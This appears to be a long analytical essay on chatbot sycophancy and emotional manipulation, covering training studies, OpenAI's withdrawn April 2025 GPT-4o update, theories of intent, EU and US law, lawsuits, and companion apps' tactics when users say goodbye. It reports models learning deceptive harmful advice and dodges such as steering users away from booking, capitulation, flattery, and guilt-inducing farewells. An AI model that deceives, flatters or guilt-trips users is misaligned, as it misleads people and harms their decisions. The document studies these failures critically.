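When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive them for their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and doubt that it shows how the model reached its answers. They had rewarded only the replies during training, but the justifications changed too.

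The obvious remedies worked less well than hoped. Adding conversations that taught safe behaviour had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful examples often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

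The experiment included no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. So it can't show how many real people reward bad advice or how often commercial chatbots have learned to find them. But it is good evidence that the training caused the bad behavior, because the models mostly behaved well before the training and badly after it. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, showed the same pattern. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but these didn't produce significantly more harm, apparently because training became unstable.

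### Where ordinary sycophancy comes from

In Version B, the chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings. For several years, this was also the usual explanation of sycophancy in real models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts the early findings. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing data where people had compared answers, that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

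Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using people's comparisons of answers. The reward comes from a program that has learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces a bias through these steps. If the people comparing answers favour agreement, the learned scores may favour it too. Whether the chatbot then becomes more agreeable depends on whether the more agreeable replies tend to score higher among those it would have written before this training.

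For example, suppose that before this stage a chatbot is equally likely to give Ruth any of four replies. Two praise her plan and score 0.9 and 0.5, while two criticise it and score 0.7 and 0.5. Praise averages 0.7 and criticism 0.6, so training at first makes the chatbot more likely to praise the plan, even though the better critical reply scores higher than the worse praising one. The paper also proposes a correction that prevents any increase in agreement while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible.

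That correction can't remove the sycophancy that was there before, and there may be a lot of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three openly available models with three sets of questions at successive stages of training. Sycophancy was already well established by the end of the two earlier stages. In the first, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in the second, called supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample conversations. Training on preferences often changed little or nothing on most of the tests. The researchers also searched the training data for sycophancy, using patterns of internal activity associated with it. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were used for supervised fine-tuning.

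The two papers can both be right, because one explains when training on preferences will increase sycophancy and the other finds that, in these models, it often didn't. They may also be measuring different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 saved versions of models from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with separate origins:

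- *Deference* means going along with a claim in the user's message. Every model did this before any fine-tuning, and trusted different sources in the same order as its later versions did.
- *Capitulation* means giving up an answer when the user objects. It was largely absent at first but present in every version that had gone through later training. If the objection named another answer, most of those versions gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely.

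Deference is when the chatbot agrees with Ruth because her message says that her plan is brilliant. If it points out the cost of postage but takes that back when she says her sister disagrees, it is showing capitulation. The later training that produces capitulation includes both imitation of sample conversations and optimisation for preferences, so the fact that capitulation appears at that stage doesn't show that raters were responsible.

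Models can start deferring to users very early in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which OLMo 2, an open model, began to follow answers suggested in the question after only a few billion pieces of text, a small part of its training. One likely reason is that writers seldom contradict what they have just written, so a model predicts text better if it agrees with what came before.

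If so, some real sycophancy began without anyone being flattered. Deference learned from ordinary consistency in writing doesn't meet the explanatory condition, even if it misleads Ruth just as badly. The same compliment could come from this consistency, from flattery the model copied, from users' ratings, or from a mixture.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Developers can also produce sycophancy while training for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five language models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer, intending to keep the content the same. They did not reward the models for agreeing with users or for making mistakes.

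They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a warm model sympathized with a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, and told him he was right.

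Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after allowing for length. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors, although the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

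They hypothesized that warm language in human writing often accompanies a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns that reluctance. Someone comforting a friend, for example, seldom begins by correcting her facts. If so, a developer who chooses a warm tone also gets a more agreeable model, because the model imitates human writing, even if no ratings reward agreement.

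A developer can get a similar effect without any training. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gave two of the models written instructions to be warm and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than training caused. Where users stated false beliefs, the error rate rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. A firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model could therefore make it more sycophantic by instructing it to be warm.

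## What developers intend, foresee or neglect, and what the law requires

A firm may instruct its companion app to be warm without knowing that this also makes the app more sycophantic, in which case its influence on users is unintended. If the firm asks for warmth because it has noticed that agreeable replies keep people subscribed, the influence is deliberate. Neither word fits a firm that knows about the effect from research and goes ahead anyway, because it foresees the effect but doesn't aim for it.

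Criminal lawyers have a finer scale. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, separates four guilty states of mind. With blameless accident added at the bottom, they fit a developer whose chatbot misleads people:

- *Purpose*: the developer wants the chatbot to mislead people, for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- *Knowledge*: the developer is practically certain that the chatbot misleads people, but doesn't want it to.
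- *Recklessness*: the developer is aware of a substantial risk of this and takes it without a good enough reason.
- *Negligence*: the developer is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable developer would have noticed it.
- *Blameless accident*: even a reasonable developer would have missed it.

Suppose the clock in a pub runs ten minutes slow, so customers miss the last bus and buy another drink while they wait for a taxi. A publican who set the clock back to sell more drinks acted with purpose. One who knows it is slow but can't be bothered to fetch the ladder acts with knowledge, and one who has heard complaints and doesn't look is reckless. A publican who hasn't checked the clock since he bought the pub is negligent. If it lost its ten minutes this evening, he is merely unlucky. ("Reckless" here means careless of a risk, whereas Baron used it for too little concern for the other person as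 an agent.)

Knowledge is a tricky category for a company with many customers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If a chatbot with that many users misled one in a million of them each week, its developer could be certain of misleading 500 people a week, however careful it had been. Carmakers are also certain that people will die in their cars. It would be odd to class them with the publican who won't fetch the ladder, so we should ask whether such a company knows of a fault it could remove at a reasonable cost.

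### Intended and foreseen effects

Philosophers usually discuss the distinction between purpose and knowledge in terms of double effect, a doctrine they trace to Thomas Aquinas. According to this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory, expecting the blast to kill the children in the school next door, while another bombs the school to break the enemy's morale. Both expect the same deaths, but if somebody evacuated the school, only the second pilot would have to change his plans. Ward and colleagues' test for intention in AI systems relies on the same difference.

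The main difficulty is deciding how closely an effect must be tied to the aim to count as intended. Philippa Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. If they blew him up, they might claim that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree. But Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the pilot who bombs the school needs only for the enemy to believe the children are dead until the war is over. He could be delighted if they then turned out to be alive.

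The company in version D, which tuned its chatbot to praise people because praise brings renewals, can make the same excuse. It didn't need anyone's plan to be bad, so it can claim that it intended its customers to feel encouraged and merely foresaw that some of them would be wrong.

Warren Quinn has the most promising answer to this kind of excuse. He asks whether the agent deliberately involved the victim in his plan because doing so was useful to him, and whether that involvement harmed the victim. The pilot who bombs the school involves the children in this way, but the pilot who bombs the factory doesn't, because their presence is of no use to him. The company in version D set out to influence Ruth's opinion of her plan because that made her feel good about her subscription, so it can't disclaim responsibility for the damage to that opinion. Other customers may see through the praise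 and enjoy it anyway, as they would a waiter's compliment. The company makes no use of these customers' opinions of their plans, but it doesn't mislead them either.

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions bear on what a person may do. A pilot deciding whether to drop a bomb should consider who will die, and needn't examine his own motives. Ruth's losses are also the same whether the company intended the flattery or merely foresaw it. But the distinction helps to predict what the company will do next. If an engineer finds a free way to stop the flattery, a company that merely foresaw it will adopt the fix, while one that relied on it for renewals will look for another way to win them.

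Jurors may not distinguish intended from foreseen effects in the way philosophers do. In an experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003, people read about a company chairman who approves a programme purely for profit and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

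### An accident that somebody keeps

Suppose the pub clock is ten minutes slow by accident. At the end of the month the publican notices that his takings are up, works out why, and leaves the clock slow. From then on, he is keeping his customers late on purpose.

The same could happen at the company in version B. In March its chatbot begins to flatter people, and nobody at the company knows. In June an analyst reports that the chatbot praises hopeless plans and that the people it praises renew more often. The managers read her report and change nothing. If Ruth asked her question in March, she was the victim of negligence or bad luck, but someone who asks the same question in July and gets the same reply has a stronger complaint.

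How strong it is depends on why the managers did nothing. If they would have fixed the chatbot had its flattery not raised renewals, they are keeping the flattery for its effect, and version B has become version D. If they would have left the chatbot alone anyway because retraining is expensive, they know about the effect, but producing it is not their purpose.

Even if the original training produced the effect by accident, the decision to keep supplying it is deliberate, because the chatbot answers people only while the company runs it, and the managers could stop at any time. The objection that failing to remove an effect isn't the same as producing it would have some force if the effect, like a landslide, happened without anyone's involvement.

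A company that measured something else is harder to judge. Suppose the analyst had found only that users liked the new version better, and the managers kept it for that reason. They selected the chatbot for an effect of its flattery without knowing that it flattered anyone. The explanatory condition could still hold, since the flattery is there partly because it works on people. But the managers are negligent if they should have asked why users were so pleased, and reckless if they suspected the reason. If they were fairly sure of the reason and deliberately avoided confirming it, American courts could treat them as knowing it, under the rule of wilful blindness.

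### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decisions involved in unusual detail.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

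Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each shift a tenth of the scoring weight towards users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would both pass if tested separately, because honest answers would still score higher than flattering ones. If both changes were made, flattering answers would score higher.

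Before the launch, the new version generally did well on the standard test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process did not test for it and did not yet include research on emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy as something to look for.

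OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for delaying the update, and launched it because the users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

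Little in this account suggests that OpenAI intended the model to flatter users. The update conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is better evidence, since a company that wanted to use flattery to gain popularity would have had a reason to keep it. However, users were complaining by then, which also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw it.

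Adding the thumbs signal looks like negligence at most. Sharma and colleagues had found in 2023 that people tend to prefer answers that match their views, so a developer that gave approval more weight had reason to check for flattery. The missing test is harder to excuse because staff had discussed the risk it would have measured. If the people responsible for the launch process thought that risk was substantial, leaving it untested was reckless.

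The launch falls somewhere between negligence and recklessness. A driver who carries on after a passenger says the car feels odd is taking a risk, but is not knowingly risking brake failure. The people who approved the update were reckless if they connected the testers' unease with the earlier discussions of sycophancy, and negligent if the connection never occurred to them.

OpenAI knew about the fault from Sunday onwards, and it behaved best after that. The scale therefore doesn't measure blame by itself. A company that knows about a fault and removes it in two days may deserve less blame than one that negligently overlooks it for a year.

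This account comes only from OpenAI, and an honest mistake is the explanation most favourable to the company. However, the account includes the testers' warning, which OpenAI could have left out. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, so it would find it much harder to claim ignorance if this happened again.

### When nobody chose the effect

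On this account, nobody at OpenAI chose flattery. Some people added a signal that usually helps to catch bad answers, others improved ChatGPT's memory, and others read the results of a trial. It may seem that a company can't have intended or known something that nobody in it intended or knew.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers agree that they should release a model only if users like it and it is safe.

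| | Users like it | It is safe | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote on popularity and safety separately, the model passes both votes and the company releases it, although two of them think it shouldn't.

Peter French proposed looking for a corporation's intentions in its decision-making procedures, which suggests applying the test for intention to those procedures. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users in the trial approved of it, and would presumably not have released a version they disliked. So the company was aiming at approval, whatever its individual employees cared about. It was not aiming to mislead people, because nothing in the procedure depended on whether the update misled them.

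In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. Suppose one employee at an AI company knows that ratings reward agreement, another that testers are uneasy, and a third that nobody has tested for sycophancy. Under that instruction, the company comes close to knowing about the fault, though no single employee does. It seems more accurate to call the company negligent for failing to bring the three employees together, which also means that it can't avoid blame by keeping its teams apart.

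Responsibility can also be divided between a developer and an operator, a company that builds a product on the developer's model. Suppose an operator tells the model to be supportive, and the model begins to endorse users' delusions. The developer is more to blame if it knew the instruction had this effect and warned nobody, and the operator is more to blame if it ignored a clear warning from the developer. An operator that tries ten instructions and keeps the one with the most renewals is in the same position as the managers who kept a version because users liked it. Blame for one company doesn't have to reduce the other's, since both can be negligent about the same fault.

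### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
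- These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

"Purposefully" seems to require an intention, while "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. One way to reconcile them is to apply "purposefully" to the technique and "or the effect" to its result. A developer that chose to have its chatbot send guilt-inducing messages would then be liable for their effect on people's decisions, even if it had wanted only longer conversations. This reading would not cover the habitual flattery of version B, because nobody chose it as a technique.

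The European Commission reads the article more broadly. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to, and it applies the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. Its examples are a system that learns manipulation from its training data, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, and one that learns to exploit human ratings. The objective may even belong to the system itself. This reading is close to Klenk's idea that a feature can have a function nobody intended, and it means the ban could cover versions B and C.

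The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. In practice this comes close to a negligence standard. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot leads some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban covers the chatbot if the provider should have expected some users to follow its advice and did not take adequate precautions, even if the provider never intended this. The unlucky draw of version A would probably be incidental. Whether Ruth's lost salary is significant harm would depend on its severity and how easily she could recover.

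Recital 29, part of the explanatory preamble, extends protection to people who notice an influence but can't resist it, so manipulation needn't be hidden to fall under the ban. It also states that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control. This is odd because the ban doesn't require intention, but it makes sense as protection for providers who are not at fault.

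Franklin, Tomei and Gorman complained in 2023, before the Act was final, that its key terms were vague. They proposed definitions based on incentives, intent and covertness, and wanted the ban to cover changes in people's preferences as well as their behaviour. The final Act still doesn't define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or significant harm. The Commission's guidelines clarify some of these terms but aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also holds that the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high. A narrow reading fits poorly with interpreting "purposefully" to require no human purpose, and a court might prefer the word's ordinary meaning.

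### Consumers and markets

European consumer law offers a model for banning practices regardless of intent. The European Commission recommends drawing inspiration from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive when interpreting the AI Act. Under the directive, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can breach the directive if it is presented misleadingly.

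In 2015 the Court of Justice applied the directive to a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for his subscription, so he paid for two services at once. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the company had made the mistake only once, to one person, and unintentionally. A bad answer that a chatbot gives by chance could be treated the same way if it concerned a purchase. Ruth's resignation wasn't a purchase, but renewing her subscription would be. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission likewise doesn't have to prove intent to show that a company's claims are deceptive.

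Laws on market manipulation are more divided over whether intent must be proved. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that investors who sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud must show intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though lower courts have generally accepted serious recklessness instead. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation allows regulators to penalise trades that give false or misleading signals without having to prove intent, but the accompanying criminal law requires it.

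A trading program trained only to make money could learn a trick its owners never thought of, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept so that demand appears to be rising. A European regulator could act because the orders gave a false signal, while American investors would have to prove something about the owners' state of mind. There is a reason for the American approach, since honest trading also moves prices and intent helps to distinguish it from manipulation. Chatbots pose a similar problem because every useful answer influences somebody. A rule against false signals works well enough for praise of a plan that would lose money, but it is harder to apply to sympathy or companionship, which may involve no false statement.

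### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have focused on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, and especially on children who use them. The first laws dealt mainly with disclosure and emergencies. New York's law requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). California followed with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (The Decoder, *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots*, 2025).

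The 2026 laws regulate chatbot behavior more closely, though their approaches differ. Colorado requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from making statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). This requirement resembles a negligence standard. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

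California's Adam's Law, signed in September, replaces the state's earlier rules on minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and must document how it will reduce those risks. By default, children get no push notifications and at most two hours of use a day. An operator that has recorded in its assessment that its chatbot may make children dependent can no longer claim that it did not foresee the risk.

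New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, bans particular kinds of output, so how an output such as flattery arose matters much less. From 1 January 2027, a companion chatbot may not use flattery with minors, encourage them to keep secrets or suggest that it has emotions, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) adds that companies must apply the rules to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, and that penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

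New York's law makes the definition of flattery more important. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Boston 25 News, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that tells a twelve-year-old her essay is good may be flattering her or assessing the essay. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague. In Colorado, the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide made the opposite complaint, telling legislators that the state's law would let technology companies regulate themselves.

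### Lawsuits over defective design

Families and state governments have also sued under older laws. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

A claim of defective design suits plaintiffs who can't prove what a company intended. In California, a design can be defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits given the alternatives. Because the jury judges the product and the maker's state of mind matters little, an AI system's habit could be a defect even if nobody chose it.

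Many plaintiffs allege that OpenAI acted deliberately or knowingly. Four of the first eight cases include a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In Jacob Irwin's amended complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025), his lawyers allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic "knowing" that some users would suffer psychosis, and that the result was "not a glitch".

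In October 2025, lawyers for the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, changed their theory of the case against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). According to TIME, they must prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which the Model Penal Code would call recklessness. This is compatible with the claim of intentional misconduct because California allows punitive damages for some conduct in conscious disregard of people's safety, even if nobody wanted the harm.

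The family's *News Alert* (2025) alleges that OpenAI twice removed safeguards against suicide to increase engagement. If so, OpenAI's purpose was engagement, and it at most foresaw the danger to users. The alert dates Adam's death to 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have contributed to it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse and "unforeseeable use". If that is right, the death would fall near the bottom of the scale.

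In another case, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her stalker's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). If she can prove this, she will need to show only that OpenAI had a warning about this man, not that it understood the general effects of sycophancy.

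On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage trust and misled the public about the chatbot's safety, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports. The states rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim about dangers to the community. OpenAI's spokesman replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

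Courts have not yet resolved whether a chatbot is a product, and lawyers disagree about what the leading case decided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review interprets the decision as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

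Litigation over social media has encouraged plaintiffs. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on the ground that design features, regardless of content, had harmed a young user. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content may be harder to separate in a chatbot, because its flattery is both a trained tendency and part of the text it produces.

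In a Florida case, OpenAI argued in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, plaintiffs won't be able to bring claims that don't depend on fault, and will generally have to prove that OpenAI was at least negligent.

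## Effects on emotion and attachment

Many of the laws and lawsuits about companion chatbots concern their effects on users' feelings. A chatbot can influence a user's feelings without offering an argument, for example by comforting her, making her laugh or telling her that it will miss her, and she may welcome this.

Under the working definition, manipulation has to interfere with how a person responds to reasons. Emotions can do that, but they are also one of the ways people respond to reasons. Someone who feels no fear at a cliff edge, for example, is not fully responding to the danger.

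### When a feeling fits

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear of a bull fits if the bull is dangerous, and gratitude fits if somebody has done you a kindness. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish two ways in which an emotion can fail to fit. It can have the wrong shape, as when I envy my neighbour a car that turns out to be hired, or the wrong size, as when I am furious for a week over a parking space. They also warn against confusing whether an emotion fits with whether it is right or useful to feel it. A joke at a funeral may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh, and a patient may do better if he feels calm about a dangerous operation.

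The trickery account counts causing an unfitting emotion as manipulation. This explains why guilt trips seem manipulative, since they cause undeserved or excessive guilt. The account also allows for exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral.

Suppose Ruth, now out of work, spends her evenings filling in job applications with a chatbot's help. At eleven she types that she is going to bed. The chatbot might send any of these replies:

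- "Good night, Ruth. Good luck tomorrow."
- "Please don't go. I get so lonely when you're not here."
- "Before you go, the library job closes at midnight, and you wanted to apply tonight."

An AI system's friendly farewell gives the user a little warmth, which is about right for the occasion. It doesn't need to come from anyone who cares about the user, just as "Have a nice day" on a receipt doesn't. The user would be mistaken only if they took it as a sign that someone would be thinking of them the next morning.

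A chatbot's claim to be lonely can make a user feel pity and guilt. Pity would be appropriate only if the chatbot suffered in the user's absence. A typical chatbot computes nothing between messages, so it is hard to see when it would feel lonely, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. Guilt would be even less appropriate, because the user wrongs nobody by going to bed.

Of the three replies, the reminder probably causes the strongest feeling, alarm, and it may keep Ruth at her desk the longest. But the deadline is real and she had said she wanted to meet it, so the alarm is warranted. A regulator who measured only how upset users became, or how long they stayed after saying goodbye, would rate the most useful reply as the worst.

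However, judging fit requires looking at a person's feelings together as well as one at a time. Suppose the chatbot mentions an unfinished task every night but never mentions that Ruth also wanted to get more sleep. Her alarm fits each task, but together these feelings give her a distorted view of her evening. The trickery account also gives grounds to object to this, because it has a standard for attention as well as one for emotion.

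Some writers would require more of an emotional appeal than that it fit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion prohibit appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. If chatbots feel nothing, any sympathy they express breaks this rule. That seems too strict outside politics, since a printed condolence card feels nothing either and can still be a comfort. A weaker rule would let a chatbot encourage feelings that fit Ruth's situation, but not by pretending to have feelings of its own.

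### The same words from different sources

A chatbot may tell a user that it is lonely for several reasons. The model may have learned such pleas from the lovers in novels. Training may have rewarded long conversations, which these pleas helped prolong. Or a product manager may have written the line after testing it against alternatives.

If Ruth feels guilty, her guilt is equally misplaced in all three cases. The explanatory condition clearly holds in the second and third, where the plea is there because it keeps people from leaving. It holds only remotely, if at all, in the first. The third is the only case in which someone at the company set out to play on her feelings.

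Ruth herself is a fourth possible source. Suppose she asked the chatbot to play a count in a gothic romance who can't bear to be parted from her. She may then pity him as she would pity a character in a play, without believing that the chatbot is lonely. In this case the origin of the words affects her feelings as well as the blame, because she knows where the words came from. Similarly, "No, you're not going" is alarming when a companion app says it unprompted, but Ruth might have told the chatbot not to let her leave until she had finished her tax return.

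Two chatbots might send Ruth the same reminder about the library job for different reasons. One keeps track of her deadlines. The other learned in training that mentioning unfinished tasks keeps people online, and it would have claimed to be lonely if that had worked better. Tonight, Ruth has no more reason to complain about the second reminder than the first, since both are true and help her. But next week, the second chatbot will still tell her that tasks are urgent when none are.

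It therefore seems best to call a reply emotionally manipulative when it tends to cause feelings that don't fit the situation, or to skew attention, and was produced partly because this influences people. The first condition excludes the deadline reminder, and the second excludes clumsy remarks that happen to upset someone. Under this standard, a nurse is being manipulative if she tells a dying man that he looks better today because she knows false hope is soothing. This result is acceptable because calling her manipulative leaves open whether she did the right thing.

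The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that nudges can't be defended merely on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded train, but this doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The same argument could apply to a developer who might object that a chatbot has to say something when a user leaves, and that whatever it says will have some emotional effect.

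### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Real companion apps send replies much like the second one. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in three collections contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

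The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and looked for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss. They found at least one tactic in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, used none.

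These figures cover a wide range of behaviour. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon, but a good host might also say "You're leaving already?" Replies implying that the user was neglecting the companion made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. In the audit, the apps often tried to delay a goodbye, but replies that clearly invited unfitting guilt were much less common than the headline figure suggests.

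De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

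| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "One more thing" before you go | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving already? | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

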